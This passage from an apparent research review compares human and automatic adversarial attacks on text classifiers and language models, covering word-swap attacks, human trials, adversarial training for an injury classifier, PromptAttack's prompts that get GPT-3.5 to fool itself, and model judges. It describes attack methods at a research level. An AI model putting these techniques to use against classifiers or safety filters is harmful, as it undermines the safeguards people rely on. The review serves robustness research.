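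Even that comparison is imperfect. The claims all belong to a task with three possible labels, while the scores for word-level attacks are averages over five tasks, most of which have two labels. The test set also has only 193 claims, which didn't go through the filters that Wang and colleagues applied to the automatic attacks. The result fits the view that free writing exposes failures that word swaps don't, but the test can't show how large the difference is.

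### Labels and suspicion among 378 readers

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 people to read film and service reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Each participant first saw five original and five altered reviews in random order, labelled each positive or negative, and said whether a computer had changed it.

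The table shows the results for five of the attacks:

| Reviews | Correctly labelled | Judged to be computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| A faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Ren and colleagues' attack | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers gave 28% of the altered reviews the wrong label. Readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The effect varied widely between attacks. Readers did little better than guessing on reviews altered by BAE, but for four other attacks, including TextFooler and the faster genetic attack, the share of correct labels wasn't significantly lower than for the originals.

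All nine attacks made readers more suspicious. When readers thought a computer had altered a review, they correctly picked out 45% of the changed words. Suspicion rose with the number of changes, and the researchers sampled evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so these figures may overstate the problem for typical texts. The two genetic attacks had an advantage because they never changed more than 20% of the words. The amount of change had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the right label.

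Participants who saw the original and altered reviews together said that 40.6% of the altered ones had new grammatical errors. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%, which fits the evidence that it misses many.

Another finding about grammar looks doubtful. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected 73.0% of the altered reviews they thought were free of errors and only 44.6% of those they thought contained errors. They conclude that good grammar doesn't make a text seem natural. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the published table uses those answers, the two figures are swapped, and participants were more suspicious of reviews they thought contained errors. This would also explain why the study reports fewer errors in reviews with more changed words.

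### How strict a check should be

In checks of TextFooler, people gave the right label in 86% of answers, but an estimated 4% of texts contained only valid swaps. Both can be true because a swap can change a review's meaning without changing its label. Changing "entertaining" to "comical", for example, alters what a review says about a film, but the review is still positive. If the aim is to show that a classifier mislabels reviews that people can still label correctly, most of TextFooler's successes probably count. But Jin and colleagues also made the stronger claim that the meaning had survived, and the evidence is strongly against it.

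Some attacks succeeded even under strict rules. TFAdjusted still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of the texts, in one case just by changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". DeBERTa, which no attack had targeted, mislabelled about a third of the word-level texts that passed every filter in Adversarial GLUE. These results show that the weakness was real, although Morris and colleagues fairly call the models "relatively robust" to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar.

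TFAdjusted's rates may be too low, because a similarity threshold also rejects good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found that raters accepted some swaps with scores well below 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The researchers preferred looser thresholds. With minimums of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, and with the drift corrected, TextFooler succeeded on 7.5% of news stories and 11.1% of Yelp reviews. The two studies scored sentence similarity with different programs, so these results don't show which setting is better.

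Thresholds can also let bad texts through. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the filters by looking for such texts. According to Chiang and Lee, the method replaces words with antonyms while trying to keep the sentence-similarity score high. A success rate under a fixed threshold can therefore be too high or too low, and only human readers can show which error is larger.

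Human ratings also depend on the instructions and on how researchers handle disagreement. In a first test by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that it wasn't enough for both words to fit the same context. In *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd workers labelled 87% of altered film reviews correctly, compared with 93% of the originals, but the researchers excluded widely differing ratings from the averages. *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a guide for users of the TextAttack library, recommends setting thresholds from human evaluation, which helps only if the raters understood the question.

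Critics of strict checks can also point out that real attackers may not care about grammar. A spammer can send thousands of clumsy messages and profit if a few people understand the offer. Morris and colleagues accept that some situations call for fewer or looser conditions. But Zhang and colleagues argued that people and grammar checkers easily spot such errors, so ungrammatical attacks are acceptable only for making models more robust. Their argument may hold for a phishing email that must look like it came from a bank, but it's less convincing for spam or abuse, where readers often expect bad grammar.

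The label matters in all these cases. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of hate speech that readers no longer recognise as hateful, which gets past the filter but fails to do what its writer wanted. Grammar and suspicion matter only if they affect what the reader does next, so researchers should specify the attacker before choosing a study's conditions.

Similar problems persist in newer attacks. *LBA* used the language model GPT-4o to check texts from several word-level attacks run under a tight query limit. GPT-4o classified between 13% and 50% of the texts from one of these attacks, HQA-Attack, as fluent, depending on the dataset. *AtomEval* (2026) examines programs that rewrite false claims to get them past fact-checking systems. Many of the rewrites that got past the systems had changed the claim itself, for example by omitting or weakening a detail. Filters for similarity or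 fluency removed some of these rewrites, but the success rates often stayed much closer to the unfiltered rates than to the rates for valid rewrites.

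## People and programs under the same word-swap rules, 2021–2022

Human writers found many breaks by adding clauses or facts, which a word-swap attack can't do. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tested whether people are also better at finding breaks within the programs' rules, by having them replace single words in film reviews. People fooled the classifier on about half of the reviews, but many of their edits also changed the review's verdict. Two of the four programs did far better than people, and the other two did about as well. People seemed to need far fewer queries than the programs, but the count left out queries that the web page made for them.

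### How the trial worked

The researchers trained a RoBERTa classifier on long film reviews from IMDb, and it labelled 93.8% of the test reviews correctly. They hired 43 crowd workers and gave each four exercises with four texts each. The workers first wrote ordinary reviews, then wrote reviews meant to fool the classifier. In the third exercise, they replaced words in existing reviews in any way they liked. In the fourth, they again replaced words but had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Only the 170 usable reviews from the fourth exercise went into the comparison with programs.

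Workers could not add or delete words. After each change, the web page showed the classifier's new prediction and confidence. It also coloured each word by its saliency, or how much it affected that confidence. Workers could undo their changes, and they had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on to the next.

The researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews and the same classifier: TextFooler, a faster version of the genetic attack, and the newer programs BAE and SememePSO. Other crowd workers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of each altered review from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per text. The researchers counted an average sentiment rating above 3 as positive and one below 3 as negative. On the unaltered reviews, the sentiment ratings correlated closely with the original labels (0.89).

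### BAE and SememePSO

The program in *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by importance, much as TextFooler does, then hides the most important one and uses BERT to predict the 50 words most likely to fill the gap. It discards candidate substitutes that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence too much, and tries the rest on the target model. In sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms.

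BAE can also insert words, but researchers switched this off in the 2021 trial to match the workers' rules, which made BAE much weaker. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests on short Yelp reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 95% to 31% when BAE could only replace words and to 12% when it could also insert them.

Zang, Qi and colleagues introduced SememePSO in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). A sememe is a basic unit of meaning. The HowNet dictionary describes each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes drawn from a set of about 2,000. SememePSO can swap two words if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. For long film reviews, this gives about 14 substitutes per word, compared with about 3.5 from WordNet or from the genetic attack's rules. The substitutes aren't always synonyms; those for "pie" include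 "popcorn" and "ham".

The search keeps a "swarm" of 60 altered texts. Each text borrows words from the best version it has reached so far and from the best version anywhere in the swarm, with some random swaps added. It borrows mostly from its own best version early on, which keeps the swarm varied, and mostly from the swarm's best later.

Zang and colleagues also showed that an attack can gain little from looser rules. When they relaxed the genetic attack's limits on substitutes, its success rate against BERT on short film reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that kept their true label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives a valid success rate of about 49% before the change and 47% after.

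### The results

The table shows how each attacker did on the 170 reviews. The valid rate is calculated from the first two columns, and a text only had to keep its sentiment to count as valid.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid rate | Texts with added grammar errors | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% | 10.9 |
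| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

People fooled the classifier more often than BAE or the genetic attack did, but they fell behind both when only texts that passed the sentiment check were counted. The differences between these three valid rates are small enough to be due to chance. TextFooler and SememePSO had leads too large for chance to explain.

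The valid rates are approximate, partly because the researchers excluded 80 texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly 3, or neutral. These texts no longer had their original sentiment, so counting them as failures would lower the rates. The researchers don't report how many came from each attacker.

Among successful attacks that kept the original sentiment, the researchers found no significant difference in naturalness between the human texts and those of any program. The average naturalness rating fell by 0.50 points for people, 0.67 for TextFooler and about 0.2 for both BAE and SememePSO, and rose slightly for the genetic attack. However, only about 50 human texts met both conditions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

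BAE's grammar was probably poor because BERT's vocabulary includes pieces of words, some of which BAE seems to have used as whole words. It changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the liest movies", and in other reviews it replaced "earlier" with "inger" and "put" with "udge".

These results differ from Garg and Ramakrishnan's own test, in which BAE did better than TextFooler. Their annotators correctly identified the sentiment of 84% to 85% of BAE's texts, compared with 79% to 83% of TextFooler's. They also rated BAE's texts as more natural. The texts in their test were mostly single sentences, while the IMDb reviews average 234 words, so text length may affect which attack looks better.

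### How much the constraints cost people

The same workers fooled the classifier with 80% of the reviews they wrote freely and 86% of those in which they could replace words however they liked. The rate fell to 49% when they also had to preserve meaning and grammar. Both swapping exercises prohibited adding or deleting words, so that rule can't explain the drop. The requirement to preserve meaning and grammar probably does, although workers may also have been tired by the fourth exercise.

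The 80% and 86% are raw success rates. A worker who doesn't have to preserve the meaning can change an "awful" film to a "great" one, and the classifier is then right to change its answer. The figures therefore don't show how often people can produce valid breaks when they have more freedom.

Workers may have made similar changes even in the restricted exercise. Their texts kept the original sentiment in 90% of failed attempts to fool the classifier, but in only 58% of successful ones. The gap was smaller for the programs (98% and 86% for the genetic attack). An edit that changes a review's sentiment is more likely to change the classifier's answer, so edits that broke the rules are overrepresented among the apparent successes.

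The trial also enforced this rule differently for each side. TextFooler and BAE reject a swap if their filters score the new text as too different from the original. The workers had only an instruction, and the web page showed them the classifier's answer but not what readers would think. In the 2018 trial by Ribeiro and colleagues, workers could submit the successful version they considered closest to the original. In this trial, the researchers took the first version that changed the classifier's answer, even if the worker later wrote a better one.

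The researchers also tried the exercise with academics experienced in language processing, who fooled the classifier less often than the crowd workers did. The paper gives no figure and doesn't report whether more of the academics' successes were valid.

### Keeping the sentiment without keeping the meaning

TextFooler kept the sentiment in 93% of its successful attacks, although raters in the study by Morris and colleagues had doubted that its changes preserved meaning. Both results can be right, because a word swap can reverse the meaning of one sentence without changing the review's overall sentiment.

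One of the reviews in the trial recommends a film to people who have trouble sleeping and calls it "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler replaced only "dullest" with "neatest", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. The sentence now praises the film, but the reviewer still prepares for "some sweet zzzzz s" and ends by going back to a nap. Readers gave the altered review an average sentiment rating of 1.0, the most negative score possible.

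This break is valid if only the sentiment has to stay the same, but not if the meaning does, because "neatest" is not a synonym for "dullest". Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves both the meaning and the label people would choose, but the 93% figure supports only the claim about the label.

People made equally drastic swaps. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, a 2022 follow-up by three of the five researchers, lists some swaps from texts that had passed the sentiment check. Workers had replaced "worst" with "best", "love" with "hate" and "idiotic" with "excellent". SememePSO had replaced "positive" with "negative" and "awful" with "terrific", even though Zang and colleagues expected sememes to keep antonyms out. In each case, the rest of the review must have made the original verdict clear to readers.

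Long reviews make this more likely because they repeat their opinion in many places. Zang and colleagues ran a similar check on film reviews averaging 17 words. People gave the original label to 90% of the unaltered texts and 72% of SememePSO's successful attacks on BERT. On the long reviews, the figure for SememePSO was 82%.

### Counting the queries

The researchers concluded that people and programs produce breaks of similar quality, but that people use far less computation. The query counts seem to support this, since people averaged 10.9 queries per success and the program that used the fewest needed 293.

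However, the researchers acknowledge that they did not count the queries used to calculate the saliencies. The web page had to query the classifier about once per word to colour a review, or about 234 times for a review of average length. TextFooler and BAE also test every word this way, but their totals include those queries. Adding one round of saliency queries raises the human figure from about 11 to about 245, not far below BAE's. If the page recalculated the colours after every change, the figure would be above 2,000.

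The published averages also leave out the cost of failure. An attacker that often fails, or whose successes readers often reject, uses many queries for each valid break. A rough estimate is

queries per valid break = (s · Q₁ + (1 − s) · Q₀) / (s · v),

where s is the attack success rate, v is the share of successes that kept their sentiment, and Q₁ and Q₀ are the average queries for a success and a failure. The researchers give Q₁ and Q₀ only for texts that kept their sentiment, so this assumes that the other texts took about as many. For people without the saliencies, it gives (0.488 × 10.9 + 0.512 × 17.5) / (0.488 × 0.58), or about 50.

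| Attacker | Queries per success | Queries per failure | Estimated queries per valid break |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without saliency queries | 10.9 | 17.5 | 50 |
| People, with one round of saliency queries | 245 | 252 | 880 |
| TextFooler | 515 | 1,821 | 570 |
| BAE | 293 | 436 | 1,060 |
| Genetic attack | 3,558 | 8,069 | 19,000 |
| SememePSO | 140,956 | no failures | 172,000 |

By this estimate, TextFooler needs fewer queries per valid break than people do once the count includes the saliencies, but people still use far fewer than the genetic attack or SememePSO. The workers might have done nearly as well without the colours, which would make the lower figure fair, but the trial had no group that worked without them.

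The programs also got more attempts than people did. The researchers suggested testing them with as few attempts as people get, but didn't do so. With 20 queries, TextFooler couldn't finish ranking the words in an average review. It would need a different way to choose words, so its success rate with 515 queries doesn't show how it would do with 20.

The trial also does not show how well people could do with more queries. Failed attempts averaged 17.5 queries, so many workers probably stopped soon after the required 15. More queries might not have helped much, though, because the follow-up found that changes after the sixth version usually had much less effect on the classifier's confidence.

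Queries are also a poor measure of human effort. Workers spent an average of 111 minutes on the restricted exercise, or about 28 minutes per review. At a valid rate of 28%, that is roughly 100 minutes per valid break. The standard deviation was about 120 minutes, so some workers may have paused for long periods. Even so, a program can make a few hundred queries much faster than a person can edit a review. The human method is efficient only when queries are limited or expensive.

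### Which words people chose

The follow-up looked for human habits that automatic attacks could copy. It compared 1,303 human swaps with those of the four programs, using only texts that had kept their sentiment. The first row of the table shows the published averages, which are on a logarithmic scale, as ratios.

| Measure | People | Genetic attack | TextFooler | BAE | SememePSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
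| How many times as common the original word was as its replacement | 1.8 | 4.5 | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Distance between the two words' vectors (0 = same direction) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Original words that express sentiment | 22.9% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 16.5% | 21.8% |
| Replacements that express sentiment | 20.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 4.3% | 20.8% |

The clearest difference is in word frequency. On average, people's replacements were a little over half as common in the classifier's training reviews as the words they replaced, while the programs' replacements were less than a quarter as common. Hauser and colleagues had found that TextFooler's substitutes were rare, and they used this in their defence against word-swap attacks. People can evidently fool a classifier without relying as heavily on rare words, so a defence that looks for them may miss human-written breaks.

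People also chose closer substitutes than every program except the genetic attack. But their substitutes were less close in the texts that fooled the classifier (0.52) than in those that didn't (0.44). This fits the difficulty workers had changing the classifier's answer while preserving the meaning.

The researchers report that people targeted words expressing sentiment more than the programs did, but the differences in the third row are small, and only the one between people and BAE was statistically significant. The replacements differ more. People added nearly as many opinion words as they removed, whereas TextFooler and the genetic attack added about 70% as many as they removed, and BAE only about a quarter as many.

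There is little evidence that workers followed the coloured saliencies. If they had started with the most salient words, the words they replaced early would have been more salient than the later ones, but the correlation between saliency and order was only −0.05. Texts in which workers had replaced more salient words did fool the classifier somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26), so the colours may have marked useful words even if workers didn't use them systematically.

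People, TextFooler and SememePSO all made more changes near the beginning and end of a review, while BAE and the genetic attack spread theirs evenly. The researchers suggest that readers pay more attention to the beginning and end. But human edits there didn't lower the classifier's confidence any more than edits in the middle did, so a program might gain little by concentrating its changes there.

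These patterns come from 43 people working on one kind of text, and the researchers had no information about the workers' language skills. Nobody has yet tested whether an attack that copied these workers would need fewer queries.

### Writers with a search tool

People can also use a program instead of competing with it. In the 2018 trial, people who chose from a program's paraphrases did better than people or the program alone. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured how much time a search tool saves.

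The target was a classifier that detects whether the last sentence of a short story passage introduces an injury. Contractors started with passages whose last sentence did, then rewrote them until the classifier labeled them safe. They could edit the text freely and were not limited to swapping words.

The tool worked much like BAE, but a person made the decisions. When a contractor clicked on a word, a language model suggested replacements that fitted the context, and the tool sorted them by how much each lowered the classifier's injury score. The tool could also suggest words to insert, and it highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. The contractor could choose a suggestion or ignore them all.

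Ziegler and colleagues tested the tool on the original classifier and on one they had also trained on breaks from earlier rounds. The table gives the average time per break, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Also trained on earlier breaks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

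The tool cut the time by 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the retrained one. Contractors also reported that the task was much more frustrating without it. The study can't show which feature helped most, because contractors had either the whole tool or none of it. It also didn't test a program working alone.

These times aren't comparable with those in the film-review trial. The injury classifier was deliberately set to accept a passage only if its estimated chance of an injury was below about 0.2%, so it rejected around a quarter of harmless passages. The film-review workers only had to push the classifier past 50%. Ziegler and colleagues also recorded time more carefully. They had contractors clock in and out, and logged them out after five minutes without activity.

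Even when a person made every edit, someone else had to check the result. In the first round, contractors wrote passages by hand and submitted those the classifier had accepted but they believed contained an injury. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of the passages collected for training. The share was 84% in the final test with the tool, but other parts of the procedure had also changed, so the tool may not be the reason.

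Many breaks were also borderline. In one passage, a character tells the narrator, "Look at your hand!" and later adds, "It's your only one!", so the reader has to work out that the other hand is missing. Labellers disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial passages in the test data, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. When Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found breaks with more obvious injuries, partly because they tried different tactics. As dmz explained in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* (2022), the contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline cases. Many of them also found a simple trick and kept using it, as some of the writers for *DynaSent* did.

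Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the human writer with a language model trained to produce breaks. No program could reliably check whether a passage contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for passages on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had flagged a harmless passage as containing an injury, whereas the researchers wanted injuries that a classifier missed. The model also kept producing similar passages, and the researchers abandoned the attempt.

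## Language models as writers and judges of attacks, 2023–2026

A year after Ziegler and colleagues gave up on having a language model write breaks, models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could follow written instructions well enough for researchers to ask them for rewrites. These models can reorder a sentence or add a clause, so they avoided the limits of word-swap search. Researchers also began using models to judge whether an altered text kept its meaning, which earlier attacks had measured with similarity scores. In a 2026 trial that compared a language model with people, the model did much better at one half of the task but failed almost completely at the other.

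### Asking a model to fool itself

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, present PromptAttack, which asks a model to write texts that the same model will then mislabel. Each request has three parts:

1. The original text and its correct label.
2. The goal, which is to write a new version that has the same meaning but should get a different label.
3. One of nine instructions for editing the text.

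The program gives the result back to the model as an ordinary classification task and checks the label. It does this for all nine instructions and keeps the successful text most similar to the original. In one version of the attack, each request also includes five examples of the edit.

A filter checks every text before it counts:

final text = x′ if W(x, x′) ≤ τ₁ and B(x, x′) ≥ τ₂, and x otherwise.

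Here x is the original and x′ is the new version. W is the share of words changed, and B is BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing numerical representations of their words in context. If x′ fails the filter, x replaces it and the attempt counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues set τ₁ at 15% for edits to characters and words but put no limit on edits to whole sentences. For τ₂, they used the average BERTScore of the texts in Adversarial GLUE, which human annotators had already accepted.

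The table shows the success rates against GPT-3.5 when the requests included examples.

| Instruction | Film reviews | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Put typos in up to two words | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Change up to two letters | 18.9% | 16.6% |
| Add up to two stray characters at the end | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 6.2% | 8.4% |
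| Add up to two neutral words | 33.7% | 13.4% |
| Add a meaningless username at the end | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 39.2% | 15.0% |
| Change the sentence structure | 48.9% | 17.0% |
| All nine combined | 75.2% | 48.3% |

On film reviews, the most successful edits couldn't be made by swapping one word for another. One review complained that the Iditarod, a long sled-dog race, "lasts for days - this just felt like it did". After the attack added the word "simply", GPT-3.5 labelled the review positive, though it was still clearly negative.

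The combined rate is high partly because the attack gets nine chances on each text. Xu and colleagues compare it with the 25.5% of Adversarial GLUE texts that fooled GPT-3.5, but those were fixed texts, mostly written to fool older models. The attack also does best with paraphrases and restructured sentences, where the filter is weakest because only BERTScore limits them. Chiang and Lee had found that similarity scores miss many changes in meaning. Without a human check, the 75.2% is the rate at which the attack fooled the model with texts that passed the filter, not the rate of valid breaks.

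When the target model is prompted with instructions, an attack's success rate also varies with the prompt. On one set of sentence pairs, success against the smaller of two Llama 2 models ranged from 50.6% to 93.6%, depending on how the researchers described the classification task and whether they included solved examples. Older attacks on classifiers like BERT didn't have this problem because those models receive no task description.

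The texts that GPT-3.5 wrote for PromptAttack also fooled the two Llama 2 models, on 64.9% and 73.8% of inputs, more often than they fooled GPT-3.5 itself. Later attacks gave the model writing the text more freedom. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has the model work out what to change in each text instead of following a fixed list.

### People against a language model

Pfründer and colleagues asked people and a language model to rewrite short personal stories to fool a classifier that labels them as true or made up with 78% accuracy. Each attacker received a story that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and had to make it look like the opposite kind while preserving its meaning and grammar and keeping the length within 20 words. The attackers saw the classifier's label and confidence after every attempt. The model was Llama 3.3, the most effective of three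 openly available models tested.

| Task | People's success rate | Llama 3.3's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true story look made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a made-up story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

Paraphrasing alone accounted for most of Llama 3.3's success with made-up stories. When the researchers asked it for a plain paraphrase, without mentioning deception, one rewrite made 35.4% of these stories look true to the classifier. When they asked it to fool the classifier, 53.8% of first attempts succeeded. Hardly any first attempts worked on true stories under either instruction.

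Llama 3.3 changed the stories in much the same way whether the goal was to make them look true or made up. It used fewer words about thinking relative to words about the senses and wrote more complex sentences, a style the classifier associated with true stories. People adjusted their edits to the goal, using more words about thinking to make a story look made up and fewer to make it look true. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of how lies differ from true accounts, but acknowledge that people's edits may simply have matched quirks of this one classifier.

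People also needed more attempts than the model to reach their largest effect, an average of 4.5 compared with 3.0. The researchers had expected the reverse because people had used far fewer queries than programs in the 2021 word-swap trial.

To check whether the rewrites preserved meaning, the researchers had 349 other people rate how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The human rewrites scored lower than the originals, so the researchers dropped the 70 with the lowest ratings, nearly a quarter of them. They dropped none of the model's rewrites for this reason, but they had already excluded 52 of its 330 attacks because at least one attempt was too short. The web page had enforced the length rule for people. If all these exclusions count as failures, people succeeded in about 40% of their attacks and the model in about 45%.

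The check was lenient because a short summary omits most of a story's details, and a rewrite could change many of them without contradicting it. Readers also can't confirm the label as they can for a film review, since people detect lies only slightly better than chance. The trial shows which attacker was better at changing this classifier's answer but is weaker evidence about valid breaks. The researchers chose open models so that others could repeat the work, but a stronger model might not fail so badly on true stories.

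### Models as judges of meaning

Instead of using a similarity threshold, researchers can ask a language model the question they would otherwise ask people. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), Chiang and Lee showed models a news headline before and after an attack and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the second headline preserved the meaning of the first. Morris and colleagues had asked human raters much the same question. Chiang and Lee asked about fluency in a separate conversation so that neither answer could influence the other.

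A model judge is useful only if it agrees with people, and people often disagree with each other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* compares a model's verdicts with those of two annotators on 150 altered texts. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges agree on 82% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.64. On whether two texts meant the same, the model's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634, so the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

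A judge with good overall agreement can still be a poor filter. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 texts, of which only 100 preserve the meaning, and a judge is right about 90% of the texts of each kind. It accepts 90 of the 100 texts that preserve the meaning and 90 of the 900 that don't, so half of the texts it accepts are invalid.

The attack in *SPARTA* (2025) paraphrases the questions given to systems that mark objects in pictures. The model used to check the paraphrases accepted too many bad ones, so the researchers added a similarity threshold, the kind of filter that model judges were supposed to replace. At the threshold they chose, precision, the share of accepted paraphrases that were valid, was only 0.671.

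Another solution is to require two judges to agree. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of paraphrases. On school mathematics problems, agreement rose from 92.4% to about 97.7% when two models both had to accept a paraphrase. A stricter rule can also reject good paraphrases, as the high thresholds in TFAdjusted did.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' verdicts were often inconsistent across reworded versions of the same instructions, even though human raters had largely agreed that the versions were equivalent. A study that uses only one wording therefore can't show how much its valid rate depends on that wording.

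The risk is greater when an attack uses the judge to guide its search, because the search may find texts that the judge labels wrongly. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) describes such an attack on programs that score generated text, such as summaries. The researchers had PhD students label some of the attack's texts and some from TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The highest agreement between any two students was 77%, and the judge agreed with the students at close to that rate. Checking the attack's own texts is the right test, although the students' disagreements also show how hard the task was for people.

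### How suspicious a text looks

A reader may suspect that a program has altered a text even if the text keeps its meaning. Morris and colleagues had treated this as a yes-or-no question. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) instead used a scale from 1 ("very confident that written by a human with no computer alteration") to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

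The researchers attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews with four programs and collected ratings from crowd workers for about 3,000 original and altered sentences. Each worker saw one sentence at a time and never saw two versions of the same sentence. The researchers told the workers that a program had altered some of the sentences, but not how many.

| Sentences | Average suspicion (1–5) | Rated 4 or 5 |
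|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Character attack | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

The scores for TextFooler and the genetic attack didn't differ significantly from those for the originals, though the differences were close to significant. The character attack made readers more suspicious than these two did, even though typos are a common human error. It could alter up to half the words in a sentence, far more than most people mistype.

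These results are much more favourable to the attacks than those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose readers suspected 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results are closer if every score above 1 counts as suspicion. By that measure, readers suspected 71% of altered sentences, but also 61% of originals. The gap is 10 percentage points with either way of counting, compared with 39 in the earlier study. The results also differ on whether BAE or TextFooler is more suspicious, and Tonni and colleagues don't know why.

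The raters often disagreed about individual sentences. For each of 315 sentences with three ratings, the researchers calculated the average distance of the ratings from their median. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 4 have a median of 2 and distances of 1, 0 and 2, which average 1. The possible values range from 0 to 1.33. The overall average was 0.61, and all three raters agreed on only 43 sentences. Choosing scores at random, in the same proportions as the real ones, would have given an average of about 0.70, so the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

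Whether an altered sentence looks suspicious is separate from whether its meaning has changed. TextFooler's "baffling and surprisingly sappy" reads like something a critic might write, but it reverses the verdict of the original. Changing "graced" to "gaced" in "graced with the kind of social texture" introduces an obvious error, but most readers can correct it and may take it for a human typo. An unaltered sentence can also look suspicious. In the data from Morris and colleagues, five of ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine review that used the words "tearjerker" and "brogue".

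Tonni and colleagues also compared the suspicion ratings with 11 automatic measures of similarity between the original and altered sentences. The correlations ranged from −0.138 to 0.023, so none of these measures can replace a suspicion check. The researchers' conclusion that suspicion is a separate aspect of quality is plausible, but the correlations alone don't prove it, because the ratings were inconsistent and the similarity scores measure meaning poorly.

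The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings. The best version averages the predictions of a BERT model that takes the sentence as input and a second model that uses 322 numerical features, including the share of words changed, the number of grammar errors and a suspicion rating from GPT-4. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.515, so they explain about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was 0.50 on original sentences but only 0.37 on sentences altered by TextFooler and 0.15 on those altered by BAE. GPT-4's ratings helped as a feature, but the researchers found that GPT-4 was better at detecting altered text than at predicting how suspicious people would find it.

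Even this modest scorer improved some attacks. Tonni and colleagues made TextFooler reject any text with a predicted suspicion above 2.5, then tested it on 23 sentences that the original attack had turned into especially suspicious text. When raters were asked which version a person had written, they chose the new one in 18 of the 23 pairs, and average suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26. The sample was small, and the raters didn't judge whether the new versions kept the meaning or the label.

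### The old attacks and current models

Researchers still use the old attacks, but mostly against old models. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on one bias dataset from 78% to 26%. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested TextFooler and BERT-Attack on three models, the largest of which has 250 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers choose these attacks partly for convenience. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) used TextFooler and the attack by Ren and colleagues, citing the TextAttack library's limited support for newer methods.

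The first tests on larger models found that they were still vulnerable. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023) concluded that the models of the time were not robust to word-level changes. *PromptRobust* (2023) applied old types of attack to the instructions given to a model instead of the text it had to classify. Five volunteers judged at least 85% of the altered instructions acceptable in meaning.

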